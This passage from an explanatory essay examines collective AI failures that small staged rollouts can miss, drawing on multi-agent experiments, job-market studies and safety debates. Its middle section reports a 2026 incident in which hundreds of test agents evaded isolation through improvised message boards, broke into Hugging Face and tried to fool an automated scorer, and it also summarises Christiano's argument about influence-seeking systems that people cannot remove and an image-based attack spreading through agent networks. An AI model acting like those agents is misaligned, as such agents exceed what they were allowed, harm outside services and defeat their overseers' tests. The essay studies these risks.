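The specific limits are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general test of knowledge. The limit also depended on the set-up. GPT-4o had a limit of about 80 in this study, but in the simulations by Flint and colleagues, GPT-4o groups reached consensus at every size tested. Those agents met in pairs, remembered past games and earned points for matching, and the researchers allowed about one agent in a hundred to differ. Large Llama groups failed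 to agree in those simulations, but only on two of the eleven word pairs.

### Mixed groups and simulated markets

Group behaviour may also depend on what share of the members are agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people in groups with AI agents changed their behaviour more than the agents did, so a large enough share of agents could draw the group towards the agents' position.

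The strength of the model also mattered. In groups where a third of the members were agents, a measure of consensus was 0.53 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.73 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The higher figure was close to that of groups in which people led the consensus, so the smaller model had much less influence. Upgrading the model might therefore change a group's behaviour even if the number of agents stayed the same, and earlier trials with the weaker model would have been little help in predicting the change.

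In most of these experiments, agents choose between names or opinions that make no practical difference. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft, simulates a market in which agents acting for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade. Researchers could use it to test a canary by moving 1% of the customers to a new agent, then all of them, and checking whether the small trial predicted prices and sales after the full switch.

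### How the Hugging Face attack spread

The July 2026 incident began during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Both organisations study risks from AI.

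The agents on the board were a small minority. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, they made up 6%.

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, about 23:00 | One agent sets up the main message board |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10th and 11th | OpenAI launches more agents, and many of them join the board |
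| 11th | The share of active agents taking part in the attack rises from about 20% to over 90% |
| 12th, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same time, including the attack's coordinators |
| 13th | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

The board's growth slowed early on, from 53 new contributors in the first three hours to 23 in the next three. Much of the later growth followed the launch of more agents, so its pace seems to have depended at least as much on new launches as on recruitment by agents already there.

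Participation in the attack rose much more abruptly. Early on 11 July, one agent reported that it had gained access to some of Hugging Face's data, and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how readily agents joined, presumably because many of the others had already stopped.

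Most of the agents on the board were trying to get credit for tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

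The agents hoped that Hugging Face's data would help them deceive the automated scorer. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the others on the board. As in the naming game, they developed shared conventions that nobody had given them, here for addressing messages, asking for help and claiming work. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

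### Whether the number of agents mattered

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others, and an agent working alone has no others to help. This is good evidence that communication mattered, but weaker evidence that the number of agents did, since a group of ten might have behaved the same way.

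The judgement is based on messages and transcripts. The investigators could not repeat the test with fewer agents because they had no access to the research model responsible for most of the attack. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI reports how participation varied with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning, but does not report how it varied with the number of agents. The two reports therefore do not establish that the number of agents mattered, and they give no threshold.

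Scale may well have mattered, if only because a larger test is more likely to include a rare event. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test of 100 agents would have a 1% chance of including one, and a test of 20,000 would have an 86% chance. Once the board exists, agents that would never have started one can use it. The same applies to each discovery, so only one agent had to find a way into Hugging Face's systems for hundreds of others to follow.

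However, some earlier runs had already shown the behaviour on a smaller scale, so testing had not missed it entirely. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had left notes for one another asking for missing files. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board during an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

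An operator who tracked only the overall rate of unauthorised communication could have missed the growing danger. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that this rate had stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

The message board also made the test a worse measure of each agent's ability. An isolated agent has to rely on its own work, but an agent with access to the board can use the work of hundreds of others. This is another case of interference, and it would also affect a comparison between models, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol used a board that the research model's agents had largely built. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran Sol, so the agents did not all have to run the same model, although both models came from the same company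 and had some training in working with other agents.

### What kept the agents going

Deleting the messages did not end the behaviour. Heavy use by agents made the shared service fail on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the earlier board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built new boards. This happened partly because the research model was being trained while earlier boards existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, so the tendency remained in the model after the messages were gone.

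Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted. But they assumed that it would also check how they had reached those answers, and many spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent passing this assumption to its successor along with its notes, so sharing information also spread the error.

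The attack faded after many agents stopped together on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, because they did not appear to have run out of budget. But on 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the service. OpenAI then stopped the tests, closed the storage areas used for messages and eventually removed the service from that research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the original research model.

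The need for such strong measures suggests a metastable failure, but the evidence is inconclusive. The impossible tasks and the shared service were present throughout the attack. Nobody removed them while leaving the agents running, so we don't know whether the attack would have continued without them.

The agents' instructions and surrounding software probably made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when agents ran with the system prompt and software that it uses in its products. Customers' agents therefore might not behave the same way. But a larger number of agents can offset a lower rate per agent. If the same reduction applied to starting a message board, the invented rate of one in 10,000 would become one in a million. A group of 20,000 agents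 would have a 2% chance of including one that started a board, while a group of two million would again have an 86% chance.

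## Many people using the same AI: writing and job applications

People who use the same AI tool can affect one another without communicating, for instance by competing for the same jobs. A small trial may correctly measure what the tool does for its first users and still give a badly wrong estimate of what happens when everyone has it.

### A fixed number of jobs

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for 1,000 similar jobs, so each has a 10% chance. An AI tool improves applications so much that employers are 1.5 times as likely to pick a user as an otherwise identical non-user. Its developer gives it to 100 applicants at random, and 15 of them get a job instead of the expected 10. The trial looks like a great success, but there are still only 1,000 jobs, so five fewer of the other 9,900 applicants get one. Their chance drops from 10% to 9.95%, which nobody would notice.

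If a share *p* of applicants has the tool, a user's chance of being hired is 15%/(1 + *p*/2) and a non-user's is 10%/(1 + *p*/2), because applicants face stronger competition for the same number of jobs.

| Share of applicants with the tool | Chance with the tool | Chance without it | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 9.95% | 10% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 10% |
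| 50% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 75% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0% | – | 10% |

Once everyone has the tool, the average gain is zero. A staged rollout would not reveal this, because users do 50% better than non-users at every step, including the canary. Each applicant also has a good reason to use the tool, even when almost everyone else has it, because the few without it have only a 6.7% chance of getting a job. If the tool costs $10, the applicants together pay $100,000 and get no more jobs than before.

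This is interference again. It violates what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, on which the trial relies.

A bigger trial doesn't solve the problem. In 2021 an online labour market offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers software that corrected the writing in their profiles. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, found that jobseekers with the software were 8% more likely to be hired than those without it. If the software led employers to fill jobs they would otherwise have left empty, the gain was a real 8%. If every extra hire took a job from someone in the control group, one group gained about 4% and the other lost about 4%, and the comparison would look the same. Van Inwegen and her co-authors say they cannot measure this displacement. They expect it to be small because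 newcomers compete with established workers, but then some of the loss may have fallen on those workers, who were outside the experiment.

The average gain is zero only if the number of jobs is fixed. Clearer applications might help employers recognise suitable people and fill jobs that would have stayed empty. Van Inwegen and colleagues favour this explanation for their result, because employers were as satisfied with workers who had used the software as with those who had not. Everyone could then gain something from the software, though probably less than the trial suggests.

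### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the early result on creative writing in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. A third of the writers worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories, at first without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

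Writers with access to one AI-generated idea produced stories that scored 5.4% higher for novelty than those by writers working alone, and access to five ideas raised the gain to 8.1%. For usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story seemed, the gains were 3.7% and 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test improved most, and the most creative writers hardly changed.

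Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The similarity scores of stories by people working alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about 11% and 9% of that range.

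The raters could hardly have noticed this, because someone who reads six stories can judge whether each one seems original but not whether it resembles dozens of others. The effect on writing as a whole also depends strongly on how many people use the tool. If two stories become more alike only when both writers used AI, then 1% use affects one pair in 10,000, 50% use affects a quarter of all pairs, and 100% use affects every pair.

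Yet a small trial can detect the similarity, unlike the effect on jobs, if someone compares the users' stories with each other. Doshi and Hauser needed only about 100 writers in each group. Their experiment couldn't show how writers and readers would respond over time. They describe a possible downward spiral in which higher ratings attract more writers to AI and the stories become still more alike. But each person wrote only one story, so nobody could respond to ratings. Readers might also tire of similar stories, which would shrink the advantage in novelty.

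*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a later review of the problem, cites similar results from other tasks. It reports that ideas from brainstorming with ChatGPT clustered together more than ideas from people alone, and that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety as essays by GPT-4. The essay comparison is weaker evidence here because it compares people with AI alone, rather than with people who had AI's help.

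*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a contrary finding. Doshi and Hauser had used the same prompt for every request for an idea on a given topic. The 2025 paper extended their experiment by having AI generate 300 plots as ten different personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as diverse as those of people working alone, and there was some evidence of greater diversity among writers who saw one plot. The convergence may therefore come from giving everybody the same version of the tool. This seems plausible to me and suggests a simple remedy, but a product would have to maintain the variety when millions of people ask for similar things.

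It is too early to say how large the effect is for ordinary products. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users, and tries to predict how diversity changes under different designs.

### Why a cover letter can lose its value

A writing tool can shift jobs from one applicant to another, and it can also make it harder for employers to tell which applicants are good. Economists call a letter a signal if it reveals something about the writer that the employer cannot see directly. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because it takes effort that is worthwhile only for more able people.

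Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants write carefully tailored letters, and 600 of those 1,000 would do the job well. The other 9,000 send generic letters, and 1,800 of them would do the job well. An employer who hires from the first group has a 60% chance of getting a good worker, compared with 20% from the second. Now suppose a tool lets anyone produce a tailored letter.

| Share of applicants with the tool | Tailored letters | Share from people who would do the job well |
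|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 60% |
| 1% | 1,090 | 57% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 41% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 24% |

When only 1% of applicants use the tool, employers have little reason to change how they read letters, and the new users benefit from trust that other applicants have earned. Once everyone uses it, employers learn nothing about an applicant from a tailored letter, and choosing by letter is no better than choosing at random. A small trial would therefore measure a benefit that disappears once everyone uses the tool.

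### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them.

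The researchers used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it addressed the particular job. Proposals averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those later written with the website's tool averaged 11.9. The researchers measured effort as the time between opening the job advertisement and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. From March 2024, the same increase helped only as much as asking for about $15 less. Workers who spent longer on their proposals used to write better-tailored ones, but among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. A high score also no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, although the time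 spent on the proposal still did.

Competition for the jobs also increased. The average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, so the average application was only 45% as likely to succeed as before. This looks much like the first example, where the number of jobs was fixed. But this compares two periods, and AI may not be the only reason for the additional applications.

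These results are all observations, but the paper's best-known figures, on who gets hired, come from a model. Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability, so they inferred it from workers' effort and prices before ChatGPT. They then compared a simulation of the market in which proposals still worked as signals with one in which proposals revealed nothing.

| Outcome in the model | Change when proposals reveal nothing |
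|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to workers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose out partly because employers can't recognise them and partly because they tend to charge more. Reputation and other visible facts don't help employers much, since in the model they account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers hire worse workers but pay less, so they are about as well off as before.

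The simulation describes an extreme case. In the real market, a better proposal was still worth $15 in 2024, so the signal had weakened but not vanished. The model also holds everything else as it was before ChatGPT, including what workers can do with AI once hired. I trust the direction of the change more than the 19% and 14% figures.

### Gains for users and none for the market

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same website, looks more closely at the launch of its writing tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. It compares workers whose membership plan included the tool with workers whose plan did not, before and after the launch. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%. The researchers treat the callback result as only suggestive, because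 it does not hold up when they allow for plausible differences in the trends the two groups would have followed without the tool.

Across the whole market, the link between a tailored letter and a callback became 52% weaker. Employers relied more on workers' past records instead, and the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. The researchers found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, the share of jobs completed, or wages.

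The clearest sign of interference is that the link between letters and callbacks also weakened for people who did not use the tool, by about 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so people who wrote their own letters lost some of the credit for them. Some of these people may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe, but a general loss of trust in letters is the simpler explanation.

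Comparing people with and without the tool cannot separate these effects. Cui and colleagues point out that their callback estimate combines a user's own gain with any difference in how the changed market affected the two groups. They argue that the market affected both groups similarly, because the groups had written similar letters and won jobs at similar rates before the launch. Even if they are right, 5.2% is the value of having the tool when many rivals also have it, and it does not show whether the average worker is better off than before.

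In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting interview, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either blur the differences between applicants or reveal skill more sharply, depending on the conditions. If the most able people also got the most out of AI, for example, their letters might stand out more. On Freelancer.com the opposite happened, since workers who had written generic letters improved most.

*Labor market signals* (2026) likewise reports that AI helped weaker applicants most, but that the better letters did not bring more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. So even the first users do not always benefit, though the examples above assume they do.

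### Treating different shares of separate markets

To measure what a tool does to a whole market, an experimenter needs several markets with different shares of users. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers in France find work. They first randomly chose what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets, such as cities, would be offered the programme (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which eligible jobseekers in each market would get the offer.

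To see how to read such an experiment, suppose that each row of the job example's table, apart from the 1% row, describes a group of cities. In cities without the tool, everyone has a 10% chance of a job. In the cities at 50%, users have a 12% chance and non-users 8%, so users have gained two points and non-users have lost two, which is the displacement. Comparing users only with non-users in the same cities would suggest a gain of four points. In cities where everyone has the tool, the chance is 10% again, so the tool has created no jobs.

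In France, jobseekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those who were not. The gains did not last, and they came partly from displacing eligible jobseekers outside the programme. This displacement was greatest where jobs were scarce and where educated workers competed mainly with each other. Crepon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit, although the results of an ordinary trial that stopped after eight months would have supported adopting it.

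The design needs many markets because it compares cities rather than people. If the draw had split the French markets equally, there would have been 47 at each share. If the chance of a job normally varies between cities with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between two groups of 47 cities has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. That is precise enough to detect the loss of 1.1 points among non-users at 25%, but far too imprecise to detect the loss of 0.05 points at 1%. The experimenter therefore has to treat a large share of at least some markets, which is a much bigger commitment than a canary.

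### When the markets are not separate

A developer could use this design for an AI tool if people compete mainly within separate local markets. Local restaurant or nursing jobs might qualify, and so might writing contests at schools that each award their own prizes. The separate markets would serve the same purpose in the experiment as cells do in a computer service. The developer would also have to keep the tool out of the control markets, which is difficult when people can get something similar elsewhere. On Freelancer.com, workers without the website's tool could pay for GPT-4, which had been released a month earlier. Even in Doshi and Hauser's short experiment, three of the people who were supposed to write without AI admitted to using it, and the researchers excluded them.

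Freelancer.com would be hard to divide by country, because its workers compete worldwide for the same jobs. Giving the tool to workers in Pakistan but not in India would just help one group take jobs from the other. The website could instead vary access by job, giving the tool to all applicants for some jobs, half the applicants for others and none for the rest. This would measure competition for each job fairly well, as long as workers didn't shift their applications to the jobs where they could use the tool. It would not isolate the loss of trust, because employers judge cover letters by everything they see on the website and in the news. Cui and colleagues found that even employers with no recent hires on the website gave less weight to tailored letters after the launch.

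The same difficulty arises for stories, articles and political arguments that everyone reads. An experimenter can give different groups of writers different tools and measure the variety within each group. But the groups' readers, publishers and critics overlap, so nobody can compare a public discussion with AI to a separate one without it. Countries with different languages are partly separate, but there are few of them, they differ in many other ways, and people translate. Researchers are left with comparing the same market before and after AI, as Galdin and Silbert did, and using a model to answer the question they can't settle from the comparison. Their conclusions then depend on the model's assumptions.

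### After the tool is gone

All of these effects depend on scale, specifically the share of people using the tool. None of these studies tests whether the effects would persist if people stopped using it. The website's tool stayed available throughout both observation periods after its launch, and Doshi and Hauser's writers had no second round without AI.

In the example with a fixed number of jobs, withdrawing the tool would restore everyone's 10% chance at the next round of hiring, so the effect would not be metastable. Trust in cover letters might recover less easily. If employers had stopped reading letters closely, able applicants would have little reason to put effort into them, and the letters would stay uninformative even without AI. This would be a sustaining effect, like the one that keeps an overloaded database failing. An experimenter could test for it by removing the tool from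 some of the cities at 100% and checking whether tailored letters there regained the value they have in cities that never had the tool.

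## Whether a staged AI rollout could miss a dangerous collective failure

The collective AI failures observed so far did limited harm. Some researchers fear a far worse one, in which many AI systems fail together and society cannot recover. Nothing like this has happened, so their case rests on arguments, small experiments and comparisons with other kinds of failure.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

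In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers who keep the systems that score well in training could end up keeping systems that seek influence for their own ends, because scoring well is a way to gain influence. Such systems would at first be useful, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. As automation spread, society would reach a point where it could not recover from many automated systems failing together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure.

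He expects the failure to begin with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave because conditions no longer resemble their training. Their misbehaviour moves conditions even further from what other systems were trained on, so those fail too, and frightened people make mistakes that add to the disruption. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer need people's approval. Afterwards they are still in place, and probably too sophisticated for people to remove.

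This account fits the terms used for outages fairly well, but Christiano supports some parts of it much better than others.

| Part of the failure | In Christiano's account | How he supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable state | Life runs normally but depends on automation that people could not replace in a crisis | Mostly assumed |
| Trigger | A war, disaster or cyberattack | A short argument that recovery would first become impossible at such a time |
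| Spread | Each failure takes other systems further from their training conditions | Described, with no estimate of how far it would go |
| Sustaining effect | Influence-seeking systems that people cannot remove | Argued at length, though he does not know how often training would produce them |

Christiano later said more about dependence in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where he pointed out that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it well, but that AI may take over this work too. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that eventually nobody could roll the change back, because nearly everyone doing anything, including the AI workers, would oppose it.

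Reliance on an AI system can by itself produce a failure that a small trial misses. For example, an insurer might have 100 offices that each receive 200 claims a day. Each office has 20 clerks who can handle 11 claims a day each, so it has room for 20 more claims. An AI system then lets an office do the same work with five clerks. If one office tries this and the AI fails, its clerks can handle only 55 claims, but the other 99 offices have room for 1,980 and can absorb the remaining 145. If the AI failed in every office using it at once, the insurer could still keep up with up to 12 such offices. With 13, claims would pile up, and with all 100, the backlog would grow by 14,500 a day.

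This failure is scale-dependent but not metastable, because the offices can return to normal once the AI works again and, if it has capacity to spare, catch up. For the failure to last, something has to stop the AI from working properly again or prevent people from replacing it. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems do this, and he calls them the key difference from an ordinary accident. Their role is the most uncertain step in his argument, but a canary can miss a large temporary failure without them, since that requires only ordinary dependence on the AI.

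A staged rollout would also miss influence-seeking, for a reason that applied to none of the outages. The systems Christiano describes would behave well for as long as people could correct them, and people can still correct them at every stage of a careful rollout. The Kinesis thread limit, by contrast, did not depend on whether engineers were able to respond. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

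### Mechanisms that need many connected agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Many of the risks they list could arise between two agents. Others depend on the number of agents or how they are connected, and the evidence for these varies.

Hammond and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024), which showed that one doctored image could take over a network of up to a million agents by spreading harmful instructions through their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for instance, 1,000 agents take about 10 steps and a million take about 20. The attack was deliberate, and it could reach the whole network only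 because the whole network was susceptible.

In a canary release, few agents would run the vulnerable model. Suppose each compromised agent contacts 20 others before somebody stops it, and each contact has a one-in-ten chance of compromising an agent that runs the same model. If a share *p* of agents runs that model, each case causes 2*p* more on average. As long as *p* is below 50%, one initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − 2*p*) cases in total, including the first.

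| Share of agents with the vulnerable model | New cases caused by each case | Average total from one initial case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 45% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 50% or more | 1 or more | Limited only by the number of agents |

An operator who went from 1% to 10% to 25% and then to everyone would see almost nothing before the last step. But outbreaks grow as the threshold approaches, so smaller steps would give a warning if somebody counted the cases and an outbreak happened at each step. The same arithmetic would apply to Christiano's cascade if each "case" were a system that had left its training conditions. Nobody knows the numbers for that cascade, or whether they would rise slowly enough to notice.

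Errors can also build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite lost the same proportion, the loss would be about 6% per rewrite, which developers could easily dismiss as minor if they tested only one. GPT-3.5 is now old, and newer models may lose less. This effect needs a long chain but few agents, so developers can test for it with few resources if they think to do so.

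The best real example of feedback between automated systems is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, and trading could be halted temporarily.

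The evidence for chaos, meaning behaviour so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict it, is mainly theoretical. In mathematical models of agents that learn from one another, chaos can become normal as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has seen chaos in the most advanced AI systems, and that most research on such instabilities uses small, abstract games.

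In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work, might first appear in a group of agents with limited but complementary skills. The general ability would come from their coordination. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and say it deserves serious attention. If a task needs five skills and each agent has only one, tests of single agents will not reveal the group's ability to do it, and neither will a trial with a thousand copies of the same agent. The trial needs the right mixture of agents, just as a test of the Kinesis cell that failed in 2024 would have needed that cell's unusual mix of shards. The agents that pooled their findings in July 2026 make the hypothesis more plausible, but most of them ran the same model, so they were not a patchwork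 of specialists.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in sandboxes, artificial markets with restricted links to the real economy. Operators could audit the agents there and track their reputations. The paper adds that high-risk sectors may require agents to prove themselves in a completely sealed sandbox first. Such a market would have the advantages of a cell. But a sealed market would leave out the people and companies that react to the agents in real life, and an open one could let a failure spread to the real economy.

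### The case for learning from deployment

Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual deployment and a greater variety of models, so they accept that staging helps. The disagreement is over how far a staged rollout can be trusted to reveal dangerous collective failures.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues for trusting staged rollouts. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump and saw little it could do except treat early systems with exaggerated caution, so it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that releasing each model reveals threats that emerge only in real use and gives society time to adapt.

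Unlike a canary, which gives the complete change to a few people, what OpenAI calls iterative deployment can give a less capable model to a great many. If a collective failure needs millions of users, a weak model with that many users may produce a mild version of it before a stronger model makes it dangerous. This answers much of the worry about small tests, but the strong model remains untested at full scale until the end of the rollout.

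The argument also depends on harm growing about as smoothly as capability, which smooth progress does not guarantee. The retry policy in the database example could also spread smoothly, but once it covered a certain share of requests, the database no longer recovered from a fault. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It also says it may restrict future models to trusted users or controlled settings if their risks become unacceptable.

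Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, the policy is poorly suited to collective failures, because a small release provides hardly any evidence of them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement a strong document given its assumptions, though he strongly disagreed with several of them.

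OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that a small deployment can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. But OpenAI attributes these failures to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A few users can more easily reveal a failure that takes time to appear than one that requires thousands of agents.

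### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that society will have time to correct mistakes because it adopts technology slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have good reason for caution, because a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

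Even popular AI products can take up little of people's time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That figure is now two years old. Their more durable point is that an organisation will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly, the organisation would stop using it long before considering it for running a factory.

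Narayanan and Kapoor also describe many protections that do not require AI to have good intentions, such as giving each system only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The flash crash supports this approach, since regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception, in which a system only pretends to behave, an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings.

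However, time helps only if people notice something during it. If the insurer moved one office a month to the AI, it would cross the safe limit after a year in which no claim was late. A manager could find the problem by comparing the clerks' spare capacity with the work the AI does, but would have to think of doing so. Proving each system reliable in minor tasks has the same limitation as a canary.

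Their argument for resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm, handles this difficulty better because resilience doesn't require anyone to predict the failure. The insurer could keep more clerks, or use two different AI systems so that one can continue if the other fails. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that they should have been clearer that resilience is valuable against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

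Narayanan and Kapoor say their case would be weaker if adoption were so fast that regulators acted too late, if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, or if many applications depended on the same model. They compare this last condition with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They leave out military AI, although Christiano's account includes wars and automated armies.

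Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have concentrated on their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both this claim and the idea that controls are enough without aligned AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is the better objection because it would hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the pace.

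In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two explain that their argument about slow adoption concerned jobs, and that slow adoption does not protect against misuse because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. They do not expect a smooth transition by default, and they think cyberattacks pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. They still favour resilience over tight restrictions on AI companies, but they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. This does not undermine their reasoning, but it makes it less reassuring, since a serious cyberattack is one of Christiano's triggers and the main defence is largely unbuilt.

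### How far outages resemble failures of society

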